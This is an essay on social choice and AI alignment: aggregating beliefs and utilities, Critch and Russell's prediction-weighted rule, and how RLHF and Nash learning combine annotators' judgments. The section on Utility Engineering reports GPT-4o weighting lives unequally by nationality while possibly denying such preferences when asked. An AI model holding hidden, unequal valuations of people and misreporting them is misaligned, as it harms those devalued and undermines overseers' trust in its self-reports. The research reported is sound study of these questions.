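Suppose the towns, each treated as a single agent, jointly win a prize. They can split it, which gives each town a utility of 0.6, or they can bet it on tomorrow's weather. If they bet, Northtown gets the whole prize if it rains, and Southtown gets it if it stays dry. Winning the bet gives a town a utility of 1, and losing gives it 0. Northtown thinks rain is 90 per cent likely, while Southtown thinks it is 10 per cent likely.

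Each town expects 0.9 from the bet, so both prefer it to the split, and by the Pareto principle the collective ranking should too. But a machine that adds the towns' utilities with equal weights, using a single probability of rain *p*, gets these totals:

- bet: (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 1) = 1.0
- split: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

A better forecast wouldn't change this, because exactly one town gets the prize whatever the weather.

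Different weights don't help either. Suppose the machine sees the weather before handing over the prize, and weights Northtown's utility by w and Southtown's by 1 − w. Giving Northtown everything scores w, splitting scores 0.6, and giving Southtown everything scores 1 − w. If w is above 0.6, Northtown always gets the prize. If w is below 0.4, Southtown always gets it. Between those values, the towns always split it. At exactly 0.6 or 0.4 the machine could use the weather to break the tie, but one town would never get more than half. No fixed weights give both towns the 0.9 they expect from the bet.

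In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) attribute the problem to a conflict between two principles. The Pareto principle favours the bet because each town expects more from it. Statewise dominance favours any option that turns out better in every possible state, so it favours the split, which has the larger total whether or not it rains.

### Two impossibility theorems

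Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum from the Pareto principle, assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, asked whether a group whose members disagree could still maximise expected utility. They imposed four conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
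- The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
- When the members agree about probabilities, the group agrees with them.
- The group's decisions are Pareto optimal, so no other option is better for some members and worse for none, by the members' own expectations.

They proved that only a dictatorial way of combining beliefs meets all four, so the group has to adopt one member's probabilities and ignore everyone else's.

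The first two conditions keep facts and values apart, which seems sensible because nobody's wishes should affect the forecast. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar result without these conditions. He used the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a person acts as if they had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. The utility doesn't depend on which event occurs. Mongin required the group to satisfy the same axioms as its members, as well as the Pareto principle.

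Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* analyzes the case of two people whose probabilities differ and whose utilities are neither rescaled copies nor mirror images of each other. If the group only has to follow strict preferences that both people share, one of them must be a dictator, whose probabilities and utilities become the group's. If the group must also prefer whatever is better for one person and no worse for the other, no group ranking is possible. Even dictatorship fails, because the group would have to follow the other person whenever the dictator was indifferent.

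In larger groups, the result depends on how varied the members are. One member must dictate the group's utilities if nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of other people's, and one member must dictate the group's probabilities if the members' utilities are independent in a similar sense. Less varied groups can sometimes avoid having a dictator.

The towns meet the conditions for the two-person result. If the machine adopted Northtown's forecast and kept equal weights, the bet would still lose, 1.2 to 1.0. It would have to adopt Northtown's utilities too, and then it would give Northtown the prize outright.

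Mongin also examined whether letting the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world avoids the paradox. Suppose the machine adds up the towns' expected utilities, each calculated from that town's own forecast. The bet then scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and beats the split. This is the same as assuming a 50 per cent chance of rain and multiplying Northtown's utilities by 1.8 in wet weather and 0.2 in dry weather, with Southtown's multipliers the other way round. The ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, but it breaks Savage's axioms, because a prize for Northtown counts nine times as much when it rains. The 50 per cent is also arbitrary, since other probabilities with other multipliers would produce the same ranking. The machine therefore no longer has definite probabilities, and Mongin writes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". When he added axioms that determine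 the probabilities, impossibility results returned, though they needed stronger assumptions.

Another response, taken in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), is to give the group a range of probabilities, each a weighted average of its members', so that it never disagrees with them when they are unanimous. This represents the disagreement more faithfully, but the split still beats the bet at every probability in the range. The conflict can also remain when individuals themselves think in ranges. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a version of the Pareto principle can be incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes even if they all share the same set of probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar conflict for a broader class of preferences, in which a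 person's sense of how uncertain things are can vary by degrees.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Most theorists keep the requirement that the group be rational and give up the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015) argues directly for this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay he wrote in 1997. He imagines a poor country with old traditions, whose people must decide whether to accept a bridge to a richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring so many goods and people that their way of life will disappear, and they welcome this because they consider it backward. The others treasure that way of life and think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen, so they expect only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is ready to build it.

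Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that the organisation shouldn't treat the agreement as a reason to build, because people's reasons for agreeing contradict each other. The bridge might still be a good idea, but somebody would have to show that on other grounds.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a starker case in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Fighting therefore has an expected utility of at least (0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × 5) = 0.1 for each man, so both prefer to fight. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, they would call off the duel.

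Their remedy is to restrict the Pareto principle to options they call lotteries, for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. If society and its members all maximise expected utility, this condition holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities.

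The result about beliefs is surprising because the condition applies only where people already agree. The proof starts from events that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. If both towns consider a coin fair, they are indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails. Society must then be indifferent too, so it must give heads a probability of 50 per cent. The rest of the proof extends this to events on which people disagree.

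If the machine averages the towns' forecasts, it gets a 50 per cent chance of rain and splits the prize. This doesn't conflict with the restricted principle, which doesn't apply to the bet. However, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each forecast should get, so without further conditions one town's forecast could get all of it.

Averaging can also go badly wrong when people have different evidence. Mongin's essay gives an example. Suppose one in ten of the balls in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Each person reports a 10 per cent probability that it is, so the average is 10 per cent. But anyone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90 per cent. Both must therefore have drawn white, so the number is certainly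 even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) generalizes this objection to the restricted principle, which can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their information. A planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the principle would already know enough to pool their information. This is a strong objection to averaging in Russell's machine, because the machine could compare the towns' evidence.

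In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler restrict the principle less. They accept a unanimous preference if some single belief, held by everyone, would also lead everyone to that preference. In one of their examples, a computer scientist needs $1 million to start a company that might make $10 million. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. An investor who puts it at 30 per cent will provide the money for half the profit. Both would accept the deal at either probability, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement. The towns' bet fails this test. Northtown prefers it only if rain is more than 60 per cent likely and Southtown only if rain is less than 40 per cent likely, so no shared forecast would lead both to prefer it.

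The two approaches differ about trades based on taste. Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everybody agrees on the facts. In a second version of his story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first result and the other wants only the second, but both think the bargain is worthwhile. Mongin thinks their agreement should not count. Gilboa and his co-authors accept ordinary trades between people with different tastes, because "tastes cannot be wrong" but beliefs can. Their position is easier to defend, because many ordinary compromises would lose their justification if agreement never counted when people had opposed reasons for it.

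### Weights that follow successful predictions

Years before his exchange with Gardels, Russell had helped to develop a rule that keeps the full Pareto principle and gives up fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study a machine that acts for several parties over a series of steps. Their main example is a version of the towns' bet in which two people disagree about the colour of a cake that a robot will divide between them. They prove that a policy is Pareto optimal by the parties' own beliefs only if, at each step, the machine picks the action *a* that maximises

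w_N P_N(o) E_N[u_N | o, a] + w_S P_S(o) E_S[u_S | o, a]

The subscripts stand for Northtown and Southtown, and the terms have these meanings:

- *o* is everything the machine has observed so far.
- w_N and w_S are the starting weights, which the towns settle when they build the machine.
- P_N(o) is the probability that Northtown's original beliefs gave to those observations, taking the machine's own earlier actions as given. P_S(o) is the same for Southtown.
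- E_N[u_N | o, a] is the utility that Northtown would expect from action *a* after revising its beliefs in the light of *o*, assuming the machine follows its policy afterwards. E_S[u_S | o, a] is the same for Southtown.

The proof starts from the fact that, before the machine has observed anything, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the towns' expected utilities, each calculated from that town's own beliefs. Northtown's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, using the probabilities Northtown assigns. Once the machine makes an observation, the probability Northtown gave it multiplies Northtown's fixed weight, and the same happens for the other town. If the towns share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

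With equal starting weights, the rule carries out the towns' bet. The weights below are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Weather | Northtown's weight | Southtown's weight | All to Northtown | Split | All to Southtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.9** |

If the forecasts were 55 and 45 per cent, the weights would move only to 0.55 and 0.45, and the machine would split the prize. Both towns would prefer the split, since each would expect only 0.55 from the bet.

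Small differences in prediction compound over time. Suppose Northtown predicts a 60 per cent chance of rain every day and Southtown predicts 40 per cent. Each wet day multiplies Northtown's weight relative to Southtown's by 1.5. After ten wet days in a row, that relative weight is about 58 times what it was at the start.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule in a simulated grid. One party wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would slip. In the first run, no moves slipped, and the machine headed towards goal 2 for eight moves before turning towards goal 1. The second party had given each success a probability of 0.8, so after eight successes its relative weight had fallen to about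 a sixth of its starting value (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). In the second run, the first move slipped. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

A related problem arises when groups differ in how much weight they give the near future relative to the distant future. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine that serves them consistently needs rewards that depend on past events as well as the present situation.

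### A fair bargain or a penalty for ignorance

The case for shifting weights is that both towns would choose them, since each expects its own predictions to come true and so expects to gain. Critch and Russell consider two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. If the nations can't agree on a policy for it, they may race to build separate systems, leaving less time to make either one safe. A rule that both find more attractive makes sharing more likely.

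The bargain also depends on both parties continuing to cooperate once they see the results. In the grid experiment, Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the losing party would expect at each step. In the first run, the estimate for the second party stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. One NIPS referee for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) doubted that people would accept the rule at all, since they often prefer a fairer deal to a Pareto-optimal one.

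The losing town's interests can also count for less in later decisions. If it rains and the same machine later decides about the hospital, a loss to Southtown will count one-ninth as much as an equal loss to Northtown, because Southtown was wrong about one day's weather. That mistake is a good reason to ignore Southtown's next forecast, but it doesn't make its residents' health matter less. The towns could limit the bet to the prize, but both might expect to gain by staking the hospital too, and the rule requires every such bet.

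Whether this is fair depends on how the parties came to be bound by it. Two governments with good advisers can decide what to stake, and can hardly complain if they lose. But most of the people Russell's machine would serve never agreed to the rule, so it is hard to see the shifting weights as a bargain they made. Their beliefs also depend partly on their schools and on who controls their news, so the rule could take influence away from people who had already been denied good information.

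The rule also depends on knowing what the parties believe. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the others' beliefs and no longer wants to revise its own after hearing them. Another NIPS referee thought cheating would not be a problem, because a party gains by supplying an accurate model of the world. The towns' bet is a counterexample. Suppose Northtown, still 90 per cent sure of rain, reports only 30 per cent. If it rains, the rescaled weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and Northtown gets the whole prize. If it stays dry, the weights are about 0.44 and 0.56, and the towns split the prize. Northtown expects 0.96 instead of 0.9, while Southtown expects 0.54. Northtown protects itself against being wrong by moving its report towards Southtown's forecast.

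### Whose forecast the machine should use

Russell summarised the result in his slides as "weights proportional to whose predictions turn out to be correct". The rule gives the machine no forecast of its own, which is odd if the machine predicts better than either town. Suppose it has excellent weather data and is 99 per cent sure of rain. By its forecast, the bet is worth 0.99 to Northtown and 0.01 to Southtown. If it carried out the bet without sharing that forecast, it would be helping Northtown take advantage of Southtown's mistake.

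Some welfare economists, whom Mongin calls the ex post school, would have the machine add up utilities for final outcomes and apply its own probabilities. The machine would then split the prize. Mongin objects that these economists don't say where the probabilities should come from. He also endorses a deeper objection, that no outcome is really final. A half share of the prize is worth 0.6 to Southtown partly because of what Southtown expects to do with it, so its utilities already depend on its beliefs.

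Using the machine's own forecast also affects Russell's result for choices that only one group cares about. Suppose Northtown must choose between a pool and private plots, and no Southtowner cares. The pool is worth 1 to Northtown if it lasts and 0 if it cracks, and the plots are worth 0.5. Northtowners think the pool has an 80 per cent chance of lasting, so they unanimously want it. The machine puts the chance at 30 per cent and gives them plots. Under Critch and Russell's rule, Northtown would get its pool, because the machine would use Northtown's beliefs. Russell could defend the plots by saying that Northtowners want a pool that works, and that the machine serves this wish better than they could. Northtowners might answer that they, not the machine, should decide which risks to take with their own land.

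The machine should first explain its forecast. Critch and Russell suggest research on helping the parties share information before they fix the policy. Sharing information may bring them to agree, since the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities can't knowingly go on disagreeing. If the towns came to share a forecast, they would no longer both prefer the bet, so a sum with equal weights could split the prize without overriding a unanimous preference. If persuasion fails on an ordinary question about rain or concrete, a machine with a good record should probably use its own forecast, at least if the mistake would do serious harm and people can check the record.

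Religious disagreements are harder, because people may start from different probabilities and never see the matter settled. Suppose Northtowners believe that burial in a garden harms the dead in the afterlife. If both towns' beliefs fit everything the machine can observe equally well, the weights never change, and the machine counts Northtown's fear in full. If the machine uses its own beliefs instead, it must assign a probability to the afterlife, which could determine whether Southtown keeps its graves. The machine would then need a position on religion, even though Russell wanted to avoid building a value system into machines.

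## How trained language models combine conflicting judgments

Nobody has built Russell's machine, but developers already train language models on the judgments of people who disagree. The standard training method combines those judgments roughly as an election would, rather than by maximising summed utility. It can give the lowest score to the answer with the highest total utility.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

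Developers usually begin with a base model that has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. They then adjust it in three steps:

1. People called annotators read a prompt and two possible answers, and choose the answer they think is better.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the reward model predicts that a random annotator will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.
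3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model.

Statisticians call the formula in step 2 the Bradley–Terry model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research by Daniel Halpern and colleagues, points out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable. If a Northtowner and a Southtowner choose different answers, the reward model treats the difference as noise around a shared opinion.

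### Ranking answers by Borda score

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar voting rule in the eighteenth century. A reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it is trained on unlimited comparisons and can give each answer whatever score fits best.

Raising an answer's score improves the fit if the answer wins more often than the scores predict, and worsens the fit if it wins less often. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against a random alternative therefore equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

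Suppose the 900 Northtowners and 100 Southtowners train a model to advise on vacant land, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer:

| Answer | Utility for each Northtowner | Utility for each Southtowner | Total utility | Borda score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.60 | 0 | 540 | **0.9** | **1.6** |
| Playground | 0.55 | 0.05 | 500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Private plots | 0.50 | 1 | **550** | 0.1 | −1.6 |

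Private plots have the highest total utility and the lowest reward. Northtowners only slightly prefer the pool, but each of their choices counts as much as a Southtowner's.

Step 3 can exaggerate the result. In the ideal case, the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to the base model's probability multiplied by e^(k × reward), where *k* is larger when the penalty for drifting from the base model is weaker. If the base model suggests all three answers equally often, the trained model recommends the pool 81 per cent of the time at *k* = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at *k* = 3. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse".

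Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose 55 Southtowners prefer plots to a workshop and 45 prefer the workshop, so plots have the higher score. If the data also include a second workshop answer that says the same thing slightly less well, everyone prefers the original to the copy. The original's Borda score then rises from 0.45 to 0.725, while the score for plots stays at 0.55. This is a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of one answer. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but this requires a definition of resemblance.

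Many developers also replace the annotators' choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win, and a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

### Why comparisons hide the strength of preferences

The recorded choices in the example would be the same if Northtowners cared passionately about the pool and Southtowners hardly cared about plots. More annotators wouldn't reveal how strongly each group cares, because each choice shows only which answer a person prefers.

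Real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency contains some information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone who prefers an answer by *d* chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). The number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. For the pool against private plots, where *d* is 0.1 for a Northtowner and 1 for a Southtowner, their formula gives:

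| Reliability | Northtowners choosing the pool | Southtowners choosing the pool | All choices for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 52% | 27% | 49.9% |
| β = 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 56% |
| Everyone always consistent | 100% | 0% | 90% |

At β = 1, the plots narrowly win, as they do under the sum. At β = 5, the pool wins. A Southtowner's preference is ten times as strong as a Northtowner's, but it moves the probability of choosing an answer only about four times as far from 50 per cent, because that probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the probability rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the answer with the higher win rate would also have the larger sum.

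Using inconsistency this way also requires comparing utility between people. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, so an annotator who reliably notices tiny differences looks like someone who cares a great deal. Edgeworth's proposal to count the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure had a similar weakness.

### How much utility the training can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the best average utility that any model could achieve divided by the average utility that the trained model does achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They prove that when each annotator makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion lower than

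(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5. The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose every Southtowner values the same answer at 1 and each of the others at 0, while every Northtowner values that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.044. At β = 5, every pair of answers splits the annotators evenly, so no one can tell from the data which answer the Southtowners want. That answer would produce a total utility of 100, compared with about 40 for any other.

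Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse than this limit. Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum, when β is large. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

The exponential case arises when annotators judge answers that the language model will rarely give. Suppose each Northtowner values a pool at 1, a playground at 0.2 and plots at 0, while each Southtowner values plots at 1 and the others at 0. The base model almost never suggests a pool, and the penalty keeps training from changing that. But the pool appears in the comparison data ten times as often as either other answer. At β = 5, plots beat the pool in 10.5 per cent of comparisons and the playground beats it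 in 6.6 per cent, so the reward model scores plots higher than the playground. The language model therefore moves towards plots, which have a total utility of 100, instead of the playground, which has 180. Gölz and colleagues make the loss far larger with an example in which the minority shrinks as β grows.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them. It looks for a way of answering that no permitted alternative would beat, on average across annotators. In practice, developers train a model against versions of itself. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the method chooses it. Sometimes no answer does, because majorities can prefer a pool to a playground, a playground to plots and plots to a pool, even when each person's preferences are consistent. The model then gives each of the three answers some of the time.

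Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per annotator. Nash learning doesn't lose to any permitted alternative, including the way of answering with the highest average utility, and this limits how much less utility it can produce. The guarantee still holds with a penalty for drifting, as long as the alternatives drift no further. In the playground example, Nash learning would compare the answers the model can give, and the playground beats plots in 66 per cent of those comparisons.

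The method still doesn't maximise a sum. In the first example, where everyone chooses consistently, it always recommends the pool because 900 people prefer it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method defines alignment as not being dominated in comparisons, rather than maximising a utility that nobody observes. The method's guarantee applies to the average across the whole population, so one town can do badly while the average stays high.

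### Overruling everyone, and asking twice

A reward model that could give every answer its own score would at least respect unanimity, because an answer that every annotator preferred to another would have the higher Borda score. Real reward models can't score each answer separately. They have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so they use features that many answers share.

Suppose a reward model can score answers only by their length. Every annotator prefers a short answer to either of two long ones, and prefers the slightly longer of those two because it includes a safety warning. Most of the comparisons favour the shorter answer, so the reward model learns to score shorter answers higher. It therefore scores the long answer without the warning above the one with it, even though every annotator prefers the latter.

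Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that unanimous preferences can lose under any reward model that adds up fixed features and learns by minimising a standard kind of loss. Later work extended the result to richer reward models. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but even rare cases matter for Russell's argument, because a unanimous Southtown can be sure of getting its boilers only under a rule that respects unanimity.

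Collecting more information from each person would solve part of the problem. If each person makes only one comparison, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one split evenly into two passionate camps, because each answer wins half the time in both. If developers asked each person the same question twice, indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time, while passionate people rarely would. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of people in the population. Developers could then maximise a sum or a Nash product, or apply any other rule. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can have a similar effect, and the time they take to decide may also indicate how much they care.

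The extra answers help only if the training method records which ones came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit on distortion still applies to standard training and Nash learning even when each person makes several comparisons.

### People who do worse than a coin toss

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examined how training affects each person instead of the average. They consider a language model that chooses between two answers to each question. If the training questions match those that users ask later, pooled training has the same effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that, for each question, draws a random person who labelled it and answers as that person would. In this analysis, the model uses the fitted probabilities directly, without the further push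 towards high scores that gave the pool 99 per cent.

If every labeller chooses consistently and labels every question equally often, this is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn person decides everything. Its advantage over the sum is that nobody can gain by exaggerating, because your answers matter only if you are drawn, and then you want them to be accurate. But when a minority has strong preferences and the majority has weak ones, a random dictatorship can lose nearly all the welfare that the sum would achieve.

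Suppose a model serves both towns and answers questions about holidays and evenings equally often. Each Northtowner prefers shared activities by 1 for holidays and by 0.2 for evenings. Each Southtowner prefers private activities by 1 for both. The table shows what people gain or lose, compared with a model that tosses a coin, when it answers one question of each kind:

| Rule | Each Northtowner | Each Southtowner | Total |
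|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | −1.00 | 440 |
| Pooled training | 0.48 | −0.80 | 352 |
| Sum, with nobody below zero | 0.40 | 0 | 360 |

The plain sum always recommends shared activities. Pooled training recommends them 90 per cent of the time, which is slightly less bad for Southtowners. The third rule, which sets a welfare floor, recommends shared activities for holidays and private ones for evenings, when Northtowners have less to lose. A sum that gives each Southtowner a weight of 2 would make the same recommendations, because the Northtowners' total of 900 for holidays is more than the Southtowners' 200, while their total of 180 for evenings is less.

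Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, maximising a sum subject to welfare floors is equivalent to maximising a sum with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. They call the method harm-bounded alignment.

The researchers tested the rules on a five-country dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons of language-model answers, using the 2,387 annotators who had each made at least 20 comparisons. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices, then calculated how each rule would affect everyone. The sum, pooled training and the random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Welfare floors removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more.

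The random dictatorship lost 26.0 per cent of the best achievable welfare on this dataset. It lost 15.7 per cent on kidney allocation, where people mostly agreed about what mattered, and 41.8 per cent on the Moral Machine dilemmas, where opinion was more evenly divided.

All these results assume that each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. For the language-model answers, a person's utility was a weighted total of an answer's 15 feature values. To test the assumption, the researchers added squared features, which let the benefit of a feature rise or fall as there was more of it. On choices left out of the estimation, accuracy rose from 74.5 to 77.3 per cent, but the predicted probabilities fitted slightly worse. If people's utilities included the squared terms, using the linear version would lose 4.0 per cent of the achievable welfare.

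The overall pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend heavily on that choice. The finding that a few people account for most of the loss caused by the floors is less secure, because it relies on estimates of how including each person affects everyone else, and estimates from two halves of the data correlated at only 0.39. "Harm" also has a modest meaning here, because a floor set at a coin toss protects people from a model that regularly gives them answers they dislike but offers no special protection against grave losses, such as the closure of Southtown's hospital.

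### Who asks and who is affected

A chatbot's answer usually affects mainly the person who asked, so choices that affect only one person or group are probably more common for a chatbot than for a government. Yet in pooled training, annotators are never asked whether they have a stake in the answer.

Suppose a Southtowner asks how to heat her house. Every Southtown annotator prefers the answer recommending a private boiler to the one recommending a shared heating plant, and Northtowners don't care how she heats it. If the Northtown annotators choose at random, the boiler answer wins 55 per cent of the comparisons, which is the right result but a weak signal. But the instructions tell annotators to choose the better answer, and Northtowners may well choose the one they would want for themselves. If they do, the shared plant wins 90 per cent of the comparisons. Under summed utility, separability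 would give the Northtowners no influence here. Training on comparisons doesn't have that protection, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the annotator is affected.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish annotators from stakeholders, whom they define as everyone an AI system affects. They note that stakeholders typically aren't annotators, and argue that stakeholders should influence decisions throughout development, including whether to build the system.

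An easier remedy is to give different users different answers. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a separate reward model for each segment of the population, or estimate an individual's tastes from a few choices. They also report a concern that personalised models could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs.

Separate training is difficult because groups overlap. A Southtowner may also be a parent and a nurse, and ten such groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of membership. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) solve this by keeping one mixture of answers for each group and blending the mixtures of all the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, every group named in advance gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. A group's guarantee compares its members'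 average utility with what they would get from the best single mixture for that group. When nearly all its members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the distortion approaches 1, which is close to Russell's result for one-group choices.

They tried the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups that included parents and people who work from home. The table shows average distortion in whichever group did worst:

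| Method | Distortion in the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Different mixtures for different groups | 1.08 |
| The four coffees in equal proportions | 1.12 |
| Same method without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The two methods that ignored groups raised average welfare compared with equal proportions, but they lowered welfare for several groups. In a second test, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the method that used groups and 1.36 with Nash learning.

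The method of Brodkey and colleagues takes account of which groups the user belongs to, but not of who else the answer affects. Coffee is the ideal case for it, since only the drinker tastes the coffee. If a Northtowner asks for help with a campaign to ban garden graves, a model conditioned on his group will give the answer Northtowners prefer, even though Southtowners have more at stake. Such a model resembles a machine loyal to its owner. The method restores Russell's result when the user is the only person affected, but provides no rule for conflicts.

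A model may also misrepresent the values of the group it is meant to serve. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) asked nine open models to reproduce the value judgments of people in 59 countries, and their average accuracy ranged from 54 to 74 per cent. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested the contrast that Gardels drew between individualists and communitarians. Three leading models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas for users in ten countries. Compared with survey data, the advice was too individualist overall, especially for Nigeria. For Japan, it was not individualist enough, apparently because the models relied on traditional stereotypes instead of what Japanese people now say. Stating the user's country had a large effect on all three models' answers, but this conditioning doesn't ensure that the answers match the values of people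 in that country.

### Exchange rates between lives

Models can also weight people in ways that nobody requested. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and worked out what utilities would best explain the choices. For each country, they fitted the formula

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

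where *N* is the number of lives and *a* and *b* vary by country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the utilities are equal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, treated about ten American lives as equivalent to one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Asked directly, the same model might deny having any such preference.

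These weights run in the opposite direction to the IPCC's in 1995. They are also harder to notice, because researchers had to infer them from many choices. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that such values come mainly from the text used in early training, so the annotators may have had little influence on them.

The exchange rates look more extreme than the choices behind them because the formula uses a logarithm. Going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, whereas a sum that counted lives equally would treat the second gain as ten times as large. If *a* is the same for two countries, a tenfold exchange rate means only that their values of *b* differ by 2.3*a*, which is the utility the model assigns to the difference between one life and ten in the same country. When a model responds weakly to the number of lives, *a* is small, so moderate differences between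 countries produce extreme exchange rates.

Critics also objected that the original prompts didn't say that saving one group meant losing the other, so a model might have been reacting to how surprising or welcome the news was. Mazeika replied that the team had intended the outcomes as changes from an assumed baseline, and that adding the words "who would otherwise die" made little difference to the size of the utilities. He also said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. This matters in practice because a system making decisions about lives would presumably reason first.

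The dispute has continued in later retests. Arctotherium, in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, repeated the exercise on newer models with a similar method. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models while varying the task, such as writing a news article or a video script. The models' preferences shifted substantially between tasks, so a model may have no single exchange rate. This weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities, but it is not reassuring, because the weight a model gives a person could depend on whether it is writing an article or a script.

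### Who picks the rule

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested how three models handle a conflict between two people. Each model was asked to recommend one of five options to two users whose ratings the prompt supplied. In one case, the first user rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. The sum selects C, by 10 to 8. Maximin selects D, because its lower rating is 4, while C's is 1.

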